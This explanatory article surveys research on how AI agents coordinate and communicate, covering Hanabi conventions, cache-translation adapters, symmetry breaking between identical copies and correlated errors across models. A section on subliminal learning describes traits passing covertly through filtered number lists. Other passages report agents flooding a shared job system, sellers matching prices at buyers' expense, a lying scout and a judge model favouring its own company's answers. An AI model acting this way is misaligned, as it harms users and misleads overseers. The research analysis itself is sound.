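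The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, like the plain doors, and there are 120 ways to rearrange them. The designers have to give the method these symmetries, and Cui and colleagues point out that finding them in a new game is computationally hard. They instead train several levels of players at once, each learning to cooperate with the level below.

Private conventions can even stop an agent from understanding its own copy. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on a small grid with two items. Each agent could see the score of only one item, and both had to pick up the better item at the same moment. At every step, each agent could send one of four symbols, which had no meaning at the start.

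| Training | Success with a training partner | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, with each other and with copies | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents, only with each other | 97.7% | 94.4% |

An agent in the first row can learn to send one code and read another, as long as its partner does the reverse. When two copies of that agent are paired, both send the first code and expect the second. They fail more than 90 percent of the time despite their identical weights, so shared weights alone don't create a shared language. Training the agent with copies of itself solves this because it must then understand the messages it sends. Adding a third agent to training has a similar effect because it makes a separate code for every partner harder to maintain.

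Language models don't have this problem with ordinary text, because they learn to read and write from the same human writing.

### Mixed teams of language models

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* also tested Hanabi teams that mixed two language models. Each player had to keep its own notes on what everybody knew. Averaged over team sizes of two to five, teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9, and teams made up only of o4-mini scored 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Even in five-player teams, where it took only a fifth of the turns, Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

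A shared human language could explain why these teams didn't collapse. Both models have learned from human writing what a hint such as "your second card is red" means, and probably also how people play Hanabi. They haven't practised with their own copies, so they have no private code to lose when the partner changes. This fits their scores with copies, where the best language models averaged only about 15 to 18, several points below the specialised agents, even with a program supplying deductions about the cards. The specialised agents probably gain some of those extra points from private conventions, though the language models also lose points by making mistakes in tracking the game.

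But the mixed team could also get an intermediate score if the players took every hint literally and Grok 3 Mini simply made fewer mistakes. The two models differ by 3.6 points in strength, which could hide a small drop in score from mixing them. Two equally strong models would be a better test, because any advantage of playing with a copy should then make the mixed team score lower than both teams of copies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* calls its result preliminary because it comes from one pair of models.

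The maze pairings support the same conclusion, since weak models usually did better with a strong partner than with a copy of themselves. For current language models, a partner's skill seems to matter more than whether it has the same weights.

### One word before a stag hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested how much a single word can help different models coordinate. In their four-player Stag Hunt, each player chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, the hare hunters get 3 points and the stag hunters get nothing. If each of the other three players independently hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag earns $10p^3$ points on average, which is more than 3 only if $p$ is above about 0.67.

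In some games, each player first broadcast one non-binding word. The mixed groups contained Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. The other groups contained two pairs, with each pair from a single model family.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

The four models quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73 percent of messages in the rounds where they cooperated. Words like "together" worked less well because they didn't name an action. The models didn't need shared weights to agree on "stag", since they all knew the English word and had just read the rules.

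The difference between 0 and 52.2 percent in the second row could reflect which models were in the groups, rather than an ability of models from one family to understand each other without speaking. The published prompt doesn't tell a player which models the others run on. In the first round, a model therefore has the same information in either kind of group and should choose stag equally often. Its partners can influence it only in later rounds, through their past choices.

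The design has other weaknesses. Madmoun and Lahlou describe the experiment as a pilot and don't report how many games they played. Each game lasted three rounds, although the prompt template specifies ten. The players sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and no group consisted of four copies of the same model. In the games with messages, each player also received a prompt to choose a word that would help it coordinate, so some of the gain may come from that instruction. A version in which players wrote a word but never saw the others' words would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of reading the messages.

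The messages also only had to announce an intention. Every player knew the rules and none had private information. The experiment therefore shows that different models can agree on a plan in one word, but not that one model can pass on information another lacks.

Communication didn't always help when a player could gain from the others' cooperation without contributing. In a game with a shared pot and punishments, one-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment, which could happen even when the others understood the message perfectly.

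### Translating a cache

Internal states are harder to share between models than text, because two models can store the same fact in different coordinates. If A's model represents "Thursday" as the vector (1, 0) and B's represents it as (0, 1), A's vector won't represent "Thursday" in B's model unless it is first converted to B's coordinates, even though the two vectors are the same size.

An adapter is a small network that learns this conversion from examples. In Cache-to-Cache (Fu et al., 2025), both models read the same input. The method converts A's cache into B's format, then uses learned weights to blend the result with B's own cache.

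Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, also wanted B to understand a cache when it hadn't seen the input. They first tested two copies of Qwen3-4B, which need no adapter. When B could see the question, it stayed close to its full accuracy with only 10 of the 288 groups of keys and values in the cache. Ten random groups worked about as well, so B was probably just answering the question itself. When only A had seen the question, B still did badly with 150 groups. The adapter therefore converts the cache across all of B's layers and groups:

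1. It undoes the position rotation of A's keys.
2. It matches each of B's layers to the layer at about the same relative depth in A. If A has 36 layers and B has 40, B's layer 20 uses A's layer 18.
3. Small networks convert the keys and values separately for each group, and a learned factor between 0 and 1 scales the result.
4. It rotates the new keys to fit their positions in B's context.

For the first 30,000 training steps, both models read the same texts, and the adapter learns to reproduce B's cache. For the next 2,000 steps, it learns to help B write good solutions to mathematics and science problems, with B seeing the question half the time. For a model like Qwen3-4B, whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, the adapter has about 300 million weights. Each direction between two models needs its own adapter, so ten models would need 90.

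The table shows how often Qwen3-4B answered correctly. In every row but the first, only the sender saw the question. The adapter's training included problems like those in the first three columns.

| What Qwen3-4B receives | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Redux | MedQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 82.4% | 44.2% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 88.0% |
| Text from Qwen3-8B | 28.0% | 69.4% | 23.7% | 25.2% | 22.9% | 23.2% |
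| Cache-to-Cache from Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Adapted cache from Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 77.1% | 64.6% | 90.0% |
| Text from Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 34.6% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 51.8% | 74.6% |
| Adapted cache from Mistral-7B | 65.0% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 55.7% | 41.0% | 73.0% |

The adapted cache from Qwen3-8B did far better than that model's text. But on the multiple-choice tests (the last four columns), the text scored about as well as random guessing, while text from the older Mistral model scored much higher. Qwen3-8B's messages must have left out something B needed, such as the answer options. The messages were about 1,000 tokens long, so they had plenty of room for a question of about 150 tokens. Copying the question would have given B everything it had in the first row.

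Cache-to-Cache was designed for two models that both read the input, so its low scores here aren't surprising. When B could also see the question, the method scored 72.5 percent on GSM8K, still less than B scored alone. The method also led B to write much shorter answers, which may have hurt B's mathematics.

B scored higher in every column with the adapted cache from Qwen3-8B than with the question itself, although a perfect translation would only put B in the state it reaches by reading the question. Much of the gain probably comes from the second training phase, which taught the adapter to elicit good solutions from the receiver. Qwen3-8B, the larger model, may also have processed the question better, but accuracy also rose when the smaller Qwen3-4B sent its cache to Qwen3-8B. The receiver then scored 91.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 81.1 percent when it read the question itself. Giving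 the text team similar training would make the comparison fairer.

When the models came from different families, the adapter lost its advantage over text on new kinds of task. The cache from Mistral beat text in the first three columns but lost to it in the last three. This fits the expectation that text fails last.

In a test closer to the release example, two agents each read documents before anyone knew the question, and a third agent had to combine what they had read. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, the adapted caches produced exactly the right answer 56.0 percent of the time, compared with 23.8 percent for forwarding all the documents as text. Again, only the adapter had trained on the task, with about 20,000 examples of short answers. The scoring also counts a correct answer as wrong if it is worded at greater length.

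The adapted caches took up 27 to 30 megabytes per question, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text. But Chen and colleagues estimate that when B hadn't seen the question, the two Qwen models needed about a fifth as much computation as they did with text. That estimate excludes the adapter, its training and the data transfer. For agents from different organisations, Liu recommends text, which needs no adapter and which people can check.

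### Traits in unrelated data

Text can also carry information that depends on the model rather than on the meaning of the words. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a student model on the rest. The student often acquires the trait.

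van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with teachers and students that started from the same weights. They told each teacher what to love and used 10,000 of its number lists to train a student. With Donald Trump as the target, a Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent after training on ordinary number lists. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish a trait's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

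Subliminal learning was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, so shared weights don't guarantee it. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. Still, sharing weights matters a lot. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

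A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta$. Their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, one small training step changes its weights by

$$\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$$

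where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the data are only numbers. A student with another base model has a different matrix $J'$, so its step is $\eta J'^{\top} J\Delta$, which need not move it towards the trait. Real experiments don't match this analysis exactly, because the teacher often has an instruction instead of different weights, and the student learns from sampled tokens.

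Some results suggest that transfer doesn't require a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer in both directions between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which can't have started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post, reports that ordinary-looking text passed positive feelings about Catholicism or New York City from one model family to another. Any model may be able to pick up such attitudes from natural language, whereas transfer through number lists seems to depend more on the model. The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to a model's weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA.

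*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a better idea of how recomputing changes when the weights differ. It uses steering vectors, directions that push a model's hidden states towards a trait. If adding the direction for a trait makes a text more likely, the text probably came from a model with that trait. This resembles B's test of Thursday against Friday, but it compares probabilities instead of looking for an exact match.

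The test used two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length. Each version's directions helped predict the other's output. They worked almost as well as the other's own directions on text related to the trait, and helped less with number lists. This didn't hold consistently between model families. A fine-tuned relative of A's model may therefore still tell which of several contexts is most likely, even if it can't reproduce A's exact words. If B needs an exact match, recomputing fails first, but comparing probabilities can tolerate some difference in weights.

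Any trait these students acquired came from training on thousands of examples, which changed their weights. The weights of agents in a conversation normally stay fixed. Subliminal learning shows that a model's output can contain traces of its state that a related model can learn from more easily than an unrelated one, but not that B would notice those traces in a single message from A.

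## Tasks in which identical agents must act differently

Two identical agents could fail at a task that requires them to do different things even if each predicted the other's actions perfectly. An agent understands its partner if it knows what the partner knows or plans, but to coordinate, the two must choose actions that fit together.

### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose two delivery robots, each controlled by a copy of one model, meet in a corridor with windows on one side and doors on the other. To pass, one must take the window side and the other the door side. These identical agents use greedy decoding, and we assume their arithmetic matches exactly. Both contexts describe the scene in the same words: another robot is ahead, so choose a side.

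Simulating each other doesn't help the agents choose different sides. If A predicts that B will take the window side and switches to the door side, B reasons in the same way and switches too.

Talking doesn't help either. Suppose that in each round both agents send a message at the same moment, read the message they receive, and then move. Let $c_t^A$ and $c_t^B$ be their contexts at the start of round $t$. We can prove by induction that these are always equal:

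1. At the start of round 1, $c_1^A = c_1^B$ by assumption.
2. If $c_t^A = c_t^B$, both agents compute the same function of the same text, so they send the same message, and each receives exactly what it sent. They then make the same move and see the same result. Adding the same text to equal contexts gives $c_{t+1}^A = c_{t+1}^B$.

The robots therefore block each other in every round. If A writes "I'll take the window side, you take the door side", B writes the same sentence at the same time.

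*Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed computing, uses this proof for processors in a ring that must choose exactly one leader. If one processor declares itself the leader, all the others do so in the same round. Dana Angluin started this line of research in 1980. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) credits her with showing that no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader in an anonymous network (one whose processors have no names), usually a ring. According to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, she gave conditions under which election is impossible on certain networks, so the result doesn't cover every network. In a star, for example, the processor in the middle has more neighbours than the rest and can become the leader.

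The proof also depends on how the task describes the options. If the robots could choose "your left" or "your right", both could choose "your left" and pass each other, because they face in opposite directions. This would not work in a passage too narrow for two, where one robot has to wait. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that hesitated at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead, but it fails when both cars do it.

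### Breaking the tie

The robots can pass if something makes their contexts or their computations differ. If each had an identity number, they could follow the rule that the lower number takes the window side. Different prompts, such as "you go first" and "you wait", also work.

Private randomness lets identical agents act differently without labels. If each robot tosses a fair coin to pick a side, they choose different sides half the time, and the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3 percent. The tosses must be private because a shared seed, which makes it easy for B to recompute A's sampled output, would also give both robots the same result every time. *Leader Election* adds that randomness isn't always enough. Processors that don't know how many processors there are can't tell a ring of three from a ring of six in which processors three places apart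 happen to draw the same random bits.

Accidents can break the tie too. If A's message arrives before B has written its own, B can agree to it. Rounding differences on a busy server, which make exact prediction unreliable, could also lead two agents to choose differently when a choice is close. But agents that need to get past each other can't count on either accident.

Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for a fair coin, because the model may strongly prefer one option. If two agents sample independently from the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the chance that they pick the same option is

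$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}$$

If each robot picks the window side 90 percent of the time, the two collide 82 percent of the time. Two agents choosing among eight targets with no preference still collide one time in eight.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested the effects of labels and temperature on two copies of a Qwen3.5 model. The agents had to take eight targets within ten steps, choosing at the same time and without exchanging messages. A target counted only if exactly one agent chose it in the dividing task, and only if both did in the meeting task. The table shows how often the agents took all eight in 150 attempts per case.

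| What distinguishes the agents | Dividing, T = 0 | Dividing, T = 1 | Meeting, T = 0 | Meeting, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% | 100% | 100% |
| The names A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| The names Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

This tests greedy decoding directly, and the result is close to what the proof predicts. At temperature zero, the unlabelled agents in the dividing task took a target in about a fifth of their steps. They would have taken none if their inputs and arithmetic had been identical, but rounding differences probably made them choose differently at times.

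One bit of difference was enough, but only because all these agents also had instructions for using it. Each agent was told to work out whether a target needed one agent or both, then work out how to divide the work and take the part that matched its role. With an ordinary prompt at temperature zero, the agents never completed the dividing task, even when they were named Leader and Follower. Both went for the same target, and after each collision both changed their plans in the same way.

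At a temperature of 0.7, asking the agents to predict each other and respond to the prediction raised success in the dividing task from 41 to 73 percent but lowered it in the meeting task from 97 to 87 percent. The predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time when the agents had to meet, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to divide the targets. When both agents act on a prediction, each changes the behaviour that the other was trying to predict.

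### Tasks that reward matching

Acting alike helps in the meeting task. The economist Thomas Schelling used the idea of a focal point, an option that stands out from the others, to explain how people manage such tasks without talking. If two people have to pick the same box from two white boxes and one red one, they will probably both pick the red one.

With greedy decoding, identical agents pick the same box even if all three look alike, so copies need a focal point only when their contexts differ, even slightly. When Yuan, Fang and colleagues showed one of the two agents the list of targets in reverse order, success with an ordinary prompt fell from 97 percent to zero in the meeting task and rose from 41 to 95 percent in the dividing task. Each agent tended to pick the most prominent target on its own list, and reversing one list made a different target most prominent.

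A task can also have more than one focal point. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs that chose among several levers, where one lever gave the largest reward and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the lever with the largest reward, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs.

Signalling is also a matching task, because sender and receiver need the same code. In Cat and Dog, another game Hayler and colleagues used, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also end the game and earn a point or less. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability $q$, signalling earns $20q - 10$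 points on average, which is more than the 5 points left after removing the wall and guessing correctly only if $q$ is above 0.75.

A model that knows its partner is an identical copy has good reason to use the light, since the copy should find the same code natural. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with its copy. But when Hayler and colleagues told other models that they were playing with a copy, most did worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases without this instruction, but in only about 5 percent with it. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal gave the receiver no information, like "I've checked the file" in the release example.

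Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and the models consistently removed the wall. In a ten-round version, the instruction often made agents keep choosing the safe option, even though they could have worked out a code over the rounds.

### Thirteen models playing their own copies

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, a study from McGill University, compared many kinds of game. They told each of 13 models that the other players ran the same model, then had the copies play single rounds without messages, about 53,000 times in all. The scores use a Nash equilibrium as the baseline, which is a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own:

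$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the players' combined payoff, $N$ is the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and $O$ and $W$ are the best and worst possible payoffs. A score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 matches that equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible result.

In one game, both players want to match but prefer different options. Two copies that both chose option A got 3 and 2 points, whereas each would have averaged 1.2 points if they had randomised by playing the mixed-strategy equilibrium.

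The models did well in two-player matching games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible score in five of the seven types of game, and two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and in a game about contributing to a shared pot. But in anti-coordination, where players gain by choosing different actions, Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5. If there are two actions, and each player gets a point when they differ and nothing when they match, random play makes the players differ half the time and scores 0. A score below −0.5 then means that the players chose the same action more than three quarters of the time.

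GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. This is surprising because, in the example with two actions, copies that sample from the same probabilities differ at most half the time, so they can't score above zero on average. Something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the models received these labels, a strong model could have used them to choose different actions. The weaker models may have failed because they didn't use the labels, rather than because they had none.

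Scores were far lower in games between two teams of two or three agents each. When each agent had three actions to choose from, nine of the 11 models tested scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game, and the best score was 0.24. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that agents find it hard to work out how several teammates will split their choices. They left out the two strongest models because of cost, so we don't know whether those would also have done badly.

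In the two-player games, the agents sampled at a temperature of 0.7, or at GPT-5.6's fixed default, so the results don't cover greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should widen the gap between the two kinds of game, because truly identical agents would always choose the same action. They would succeed in every matching game and fail in every game that requires different actions.

In some games, copies should do well if each assumes that the other will act as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Exact copies can only do the same thing, so cooperation is their best choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) proves more generally that exact copies play whatever shared strategy is best for everyone, but notes that exact copies are rare in practice. In the corridor, the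 best shared strategy is for each robot to toss a coin, which greedy decoding rules out.

### When many agents have the same idea

Anthropic's experiments show similar collisions in groups that were free to plan their own work. In one, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. Those 18 had all started at once, so none could see what the others had chosen. In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program for drawing realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself.

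Collisions do much more harm when agents compete for a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system that could handle only a few at a time, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. Numbered places in a queue or random waiting times would have separated the requests, just as numbers and coins separate the robots.

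Acting alike didn't reliably produce good results in social games either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, although they would have done better by cooperating. In a pricing game, sellers without any private channel matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, which benefited the sellers at the buyers' expense.

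Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude.

### False messages that the receiver understands perfectly

Copies can also share a mistake. Suppose the release file gives the date 5 November as "05/11". A reads it as 11 May and writes "The release is on 11 May." B understands exactly what A concluded, so the communication succeeded. If B opens the file to check, it will probably misread the date in the same way and confirm the mistake.

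An agent can often catch an error when two reports contradict each other. In one of Anthropic's tests, a listener chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually conflict with an honest report. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. If all the scouts had made the same mistake, their reports would have agreed, and even the best listener would have had no contradiction to notice. Agents in the hidden-profile tests also tended to defer when the others agreed, so a shared mistake can look like independent confirmation.

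When two different models both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they tend to choose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for pairs of models on two leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong.

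Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out how often the two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by dividing the number of questions on which both give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, 10 of them in common, and choose the same wrong option on 6. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 6/10, or 0.6, while the newer one gives 6/30, or 0.2. The newer paper also uses other models to estimate how likely each wrong option is to be chosen, because unrelated models may all choose the same one. This estimate helps show whether two models are unusually alike, but a receiver that makes the same mistake as the sender accepts the false message even if unrelated models would make that mistake too.

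In the example, B would repeat 6 of A's 20 mistakes and so could catch the other 14. A copy with the same context and greedy decoding would repeat all 20.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

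*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If $n$ forecasters have errors of the same size with correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

Averaging the forecasts of three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15 percent of the variance of a single forecast, whereas averaging those of three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53 percent.

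### Mixing models

These results weaken the case for mixing models to protect against shared mistakes, but they don't remove it. In Kim and colleagues' data, after adjusting for accuracy, pairs of models from different companies agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points less than pairs from the same company. A different model is still much better than a copy that is certain to repeat the mistake, but a copy with a different context may not repeat it.

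Mixing models might also help agents divide work, since different models are less likely to choose the same target. Yuan, Fang and colleagues tested this by pairing the Qwen model with a Gemma model. The table shows success averaged over dividing tasks, meeting tasks and tasks that combined the two. The agents were named Leader and Follower and sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

| Instructions | Two Qwen agents | Two Gemma agents | One of each |
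|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 64.7% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| Predict the partner | 71.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 53.3% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Derive a division of the work | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The mixed pair did better than two Qwen agents partly because Gemma is better at the task. In the third row, the mixed pair did no better than two Gemmas. But it beat both pairs of copies when the agents predicted each other, so a difference between models can be useful in itself. In the last row, however, copies with labels and suitable instructions did almost perfectly without a second model.

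However, different models may use different conventions. In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 decided that a light naturally meant a dog. Both models' written reasoning sounded plausible, and neither could correct the other because the game allowed no further messages. Mixed pairs averaged well below the game's safe 5 points. Models with different weights also can't exactly recompute each other's computations, and passing caches between them is harder.

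A mixed team can avoid most of these drawbacks if the second model only checks finished work, because it then needs only ordinary text. But Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others marks wrong answers as correct if it would have given them itself. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. A good checker should therefore come from another company and be at least as accurate as the model it checks. It also needs evidence that doesn't depend on either model's reading. In the release example, a calendar entry that spells out "5 November" would expose the error even to another copy of A.
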